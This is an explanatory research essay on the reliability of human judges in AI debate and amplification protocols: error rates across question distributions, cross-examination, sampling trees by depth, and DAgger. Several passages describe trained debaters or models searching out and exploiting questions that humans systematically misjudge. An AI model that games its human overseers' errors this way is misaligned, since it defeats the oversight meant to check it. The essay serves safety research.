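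*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a rule. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either picks one to pursue or shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from her supporting papers exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching a lie, so he can win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

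Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each claim separately, whereas an earlier protocol's guarantee held only on average over many claims. But the "worst case" here is the worst claim Alice might defend, and a person still judges the last sub-claim directly. Li and colleagues treat that judgment as a black box, as earlier theoretical work on debate did. The rule limits the damage a few bad sub-claims can do, but it can't identify the ones people tend to misjudge.

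### Whose questions ε refers to

ε has no definite meaning until we specify ν. Irving considers two candidates: the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that reach the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well. He calls these "super different".

Suppose people are wrong on one in 1,000 natural questions, and questions about unopened pointers also make up one in 1,000. People could be wrong about every pointer question without violating the assumption. Debaters who learned to ask mainly about pointers would then get mostly wrong answers. In the earlier bound, W is 1,000 and the ordinary error rate is one in 1,000, so the limit is 100%. Irving concludes that a low error rate on the natural distribution isn't enough for safety.

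Bob's right of rejection would protect us here, but it would make the protocol useless for these questions. He could reject all of them while staying within his limit, so Alice could never win with an argument that depended on one. Wei Dai raised this difficulty with an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. He replaced the person with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can correctly determine whether any given computer program will ever stop. Suppose the debate is about one program, and ν weights all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of programs have answers that bear on this one, so Bob can reject all of those answers. Alice then has little chance of winning unless she can prove her answer without the oracle.

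Dai's analogy assumes that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate, as he does in the more detailed version of Irving's protocol. The classifier in that version is large because it needs a verdict on every possible question. Irving handles this by adapting cross-examination, an earlier method of catching inconsistent debaters by questioning saved copies of them. The system shows Bob the question and saves a copy of his state, called Cliff. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject a given query, and the system resets him after each answer so that he can't adapt his answers to earlier queries. The system draws questions from ν to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many, then lets Alice and Bob debate, with Bob deciding the answers to the queries Cliff rejects.

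Cliff may still have to work out a great deal in advance. Irving considered building him gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but saw no way to do it. Different parts of the tree can ask overlapping questions, so each branch can't simply be given its own share of the rejections. This is the same overlap that makes deep questions common in Christiano's argument. Researchers also can't fully test the method on people because, as AISI notes, they can't save a copy of a human debater's mental state. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the same research agenda, lists as still open the related problem of whether one debater could block the questions that exploit people's systematic biases.

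The induced distribution avoids the problem with pointers, because Bob may reject only a small share of the questions that come up in the debate. Irving also points out that we always know this distribution, because we can observe it in the trained debaters' behaviour, but we may not know the natural one. For an amplification tree, designers could record the questions as the tree runs.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, measure the error rate only on the questions that a computation itself asks. They call the computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers to those questions are wrong. In one of their protocols, the checker of an ε-robust computation needs to ask people only on the order of 1/ε questions, however many the full computation would ask. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote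 among several people. Rephrasing might remove an error that one wording causes, but neither method helps with an error that people make however we ask.

But we don't know how often people err on an induced distribution until somebody tests them on it. Irving stresses that the limit on errors remains an assumption whichever distribution we choose. The induced distribution also shifts as debaters improve or designers change the rules, so an error rate measured early in training may not hold for the questions people receive later.

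### Setting ε without an answer key

Dai asked Irving how anyone would choose a value for ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many of the questions a person would have to answer, we have no source of correct answers to compare with theirs.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Sometimes we can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with greater expertise and more time. If we also know ν, which he admitted is hard, comparing the two sets of answers gives some information about ε. Alternatively, we could set ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe. Designers would raise it until the system stopped making progress on some task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected to use it for a number of safety settings.

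The first option would work well for errors that come from haste or ignorance. Suppose one person answers 1,000 leaf questions quickly, a team of specialists spends a week on each, and they disagree on 20. If the team is right each time, the measured error rate is 2%. But the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the person and the team share. Expertise doesn't always remove such mistakes, since even specialist philosophers showed the same order effects as everyone else. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the more general claim that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

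With the second option, designers find the largest allowance for errors that still lets the system do its job. People's real error rate could exceed this allowance, and the procedure would not show it. The method is still better than choosing a number arbitrarily, since it gives as much protection as possible while keeping the system useful.

The safety case that Irving's team sketched has the same gap. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) require human input to be reliable "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". They suggest running trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and comparing people's judgments with those answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, where researchers could at least check whether the judgments look reasonable and whether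 people fall for known biases. They also list what error level would be low enough as an open question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, but leaves both figures to be supplied for each application.

A single error rate, ε, may also be too simple, because it doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed, and that these mistakes tend to be fairly random. Someone who is being manipulated makes mistakes in a predictable direction.

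### Errors met by chance and errors found by search

An average error rate weights each question by how often it comes up, but a search can choose which question to ask. If people go wrong on one question in a million, a program that tries a million random questions has a 63% chance of finding at least one error. If the program can recognise the error, it can then ask that question every time, and the failure rate in use would be 100% even though the average over typical questions was still one in a million.

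The W bound also shows how much searching this takes. A program that draws n questions and keeps one of them can make any question at most n times as likely as before. Choosing among 1,000 candidates therefore raises a rate of one in a million to at most one in a thousand. But selection multiplies with depth, so mild selection at each step can have a large total effect. If a model considers only ten possible subquestions at each split and keeps the one it ranks highest, six splits can make a question up to a million times as likely. To reach that limit, the model would have to predict at depth 1 which questions lead towards an error at depth 6, so the actual increase may be smaller.

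The effect of errors depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. In the majority-vote tree, errors on 4.7% of the bottom questions reverse the final answer if they are carefully placed, but do almost no harm if they fall at random. In the random case, about one node in 1,000 at the next level up would return a wrong answer, and two levels up the errors would practically vanish.

How the model learns determines whether anything in the tree searches for errors. In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitation, so nothing rewarded it for finding a question that people misjudge. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead derive a reward from the amplified answers and train X to maximise it. Training would then favour any answer that scores highly, even if it does so because somebody made a mistake. In debate, the debaters are trained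 from the start with a reward for winning. If one judge makes an error, others are likely to make it too, because, according to UK AISI, human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that the system uses its remaining errors as skilfully as possible to cause harm. They then argue that an AI agent doing research in an offline data centre, with no questions that involve value judgments, would need many separate bad actions to do serious damage. Their argument doesn't cover settings where a few errors could be disastrous.

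Designers of an amplification tree would therefore want to know both the average error rate and how many attempts a determined searcher needs to find an error. The proposed test of 100 million random queries would partly measure the latter.

### Sampling the tree level by level

A study of drift could record trees and draw the same number of questions from each depth, since a random sample of nodes would come mostly from the bottom. To draw a question at depth 6, researchers could start from a top question, pick one of its subquestions at random, then pick one of that subquestion's own subquestions, and so on down to depth 6. They should use a new tree for each draw, because questions from the same tree share ancestors, and one bad split near the top could affect a fifth of the sample.

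They would then have to score how typical the questions are. One way is to train a program to tell ordinary questions from those at depth 6. Its success rate gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of questions. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the program correctly labels 80% of new examples, with equal numbers of both kinds, the distance is probably at least 0.6, because a success rate of a implies a distance of at least 2a − 1. A low success rate is weaker evidence that the distributions are similar, since a better program might find a difference that this one missed. The comparison could also detect a gradual spread of alarmed questions.

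Errors should be measured separately from typicality, because people may answer strange questions well and ordinary ones badly. Experts should answer the sampled questions again with full context, including the top question, the branch in between and any documents behind the pointers. They shouldn't see the node's answer first, since it could influence them. A second group of experts could answer the same fragments without the extra context. If both groups disagree with the node, the person at the node probably judged the fragment badly. If only the group with context disagrees, missing context is the more likely cause. Researchers would need to fix the first problem by briefing the person and the second by changing how people split questions.

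This is Irving's first option applied at each depth, and it has the same weakness, since the experts may share the person's systematic errors. They also can't properly re-answer a question whose full context is longer than anyone can read.

Ruling out rare failures requires a large sample. If experts find no failures in 3,000 questions at depth 6, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, because at that rate a sample that size would contain no failures about 5% of the time. The 15,625 questions at that depth could then include about 16 failures. To be equally confident that the expected number is below one, researchers would need to check about 47,000 questions without finding a failure. At half an hour each, that is roughly 12 years of work for one expert. Even this would only bound how often failures come up by chance, and a searcher doesn't draw questions at random.

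Checking whether common errors increase with depth takes far fewer questions. If people answer 1% of ordinary questions incorrectly and 2% of those at depth 6, about 2,300 questions from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could also measure a single split and extrapolate. Suppose one split moves the distribution of questions from D₀, the ordinary questions, to D₁, a total variation distance of δ. Applying the same splitting step to D₀ and D₁ gives D₁ and D₂. Applying the same step to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the distance between D₁ and D₂ is at most δ. Each further split likewise adds at most δ, so after d splits the distance from D₀ is at most dδ. The error rate can therefore rise by at most dδ, even if people get every displaced question wrong.

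The toy calculation with invented numbers shows how loose this limit is. In that calculation, a split makes 20% of ordinary questions unfamiliar, so δ is 20%. At depth 2 the limit is 40%, fairly close to the actual 34%. At depth 6 it is 120%, which rules nothing out, while the actual figure is 59%. The limit doesn't account for unfamiliar questions that lead back to ordinary ones.

In the table, r is the error rate on ordinary questions, and the examples set it at one in a million.

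| What we know about questions at depth d | Limit on the error rate there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None is more than W times as likely as ordinarily | W · r | W = 1,000: 0.1% |
| A share u never comes up ordinarily; the rest are at most W times as likely | u + W · r | u = 5%, W = 1,000: 5.1% |
| One split moves ordinary questions by δ | r + dδ | δ = 1%, d = 6: about 6% |
| They have nothing in common with ordinary questions | None | Up to 100% |

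The dδ limit requires less information than the first limit because it allows for questions that nobody has asked before, but a tiny ordinary error rate does little to lower it. Even if δ is only 0.1%, the limit at depth 6 is 0.6%, thousands of times the ordinary rate.

The limit also depends on people splitting questions in the same way at every level, and on every question leading to another. Real branches end when somebody answers directly, which can greatly change the mix of questions that remain. Suppose 1% of questions are odd and people always split those, but they split only 10% of the rest. Odd questions then make up about 9% of those that people split. Researchers could restore the limit by treating an answered question as if it passed down unchanged, but the result would then describe finished and unfinished branches together. If the way people split questions changes with depth,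 researchers have to measure each level separately.

### A model that copies the person

The models that answer most of the nodes may imitate the person almost perfectly on the questions used to test them, then receive different questions because of their own earlier mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this in programs that learn by copying an expert, for example how to steer a car. Suppose a program disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert normally meets. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²ε, because one mistake can take the car to a part of the road the expert never visited, where the program has learned nothing and may go on making mistakes. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the total would be about Tε. With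 T at 100 and ε at 0.001, that is the difference between ten mistakes and 0.1.

Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the program drive. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the program reached, and the researchers add these examples to the training data and retrain the program on all of it. The process then repeats. With enough rounds, the limit on how much worse the program does than the expert grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from a single mistake with little lasting harm. In tests on Super Mario Bros., a racing game and handwriting recognition, DAgger matched or beat earlier methods.

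The training procedure in the 2018 amplification experiments deals with a similar feedback loop. The model that learns to imitate H has to interpret X's replies, which keep changing as X learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore run everything in parallel, so that H keeps answering questions with the current X's help and the model keeps learning from the transcripts. As in DAgger, H responds to situations that the current model created.

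The training questions also need to include enough of the kinds X will receive as a helper. In the repeated-shuffle task, if the number of shuffles had been drawn evenly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would have involved 32 or more shuffles, and only about 3% would have involved two or three. Yet every question about more shuffles eventually leads to these small ones. Christiano and colleagues instead gave each of five size ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) an equal chance. No subquestion at any depth is then more than five times as likely as it is in training, so W is at most 5. They could do this because they knew in advance how every question would split.

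With real questions, designers would have to run the tree to find out which questions it produces. They could then train and test on a mixture with equal shares from depths 0 to 6. Each depth would make up a seventh of the mixture, so X's error rate at any depth would be at most seven times its average over the mixture.

Ross and colleagues count only disagreements with the expert as errors, and collecting more examples from deep in the tree reduces only those errors. Buhl and colleagues ask for one limit on how far people's judgments depart from the truth and a separate limit on how far the simulated judge departs from people. If a person is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions at depth 6 and the model disagrees with the person on 0.5%, the model is wrong on between 1.5% and 2.5%. If further training removes the disagreement, the model is wrong on the same 2% of questions as the person.

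DAgger also needs an expert who knows what to do in the unusual situations the learner reaches. A good driver who sees a car half off the road can usually say which way to turn the wheel. In an amplification tree, the expert is a person looking at a fragment from depth 6, and we set out to test how well people judge such questions.
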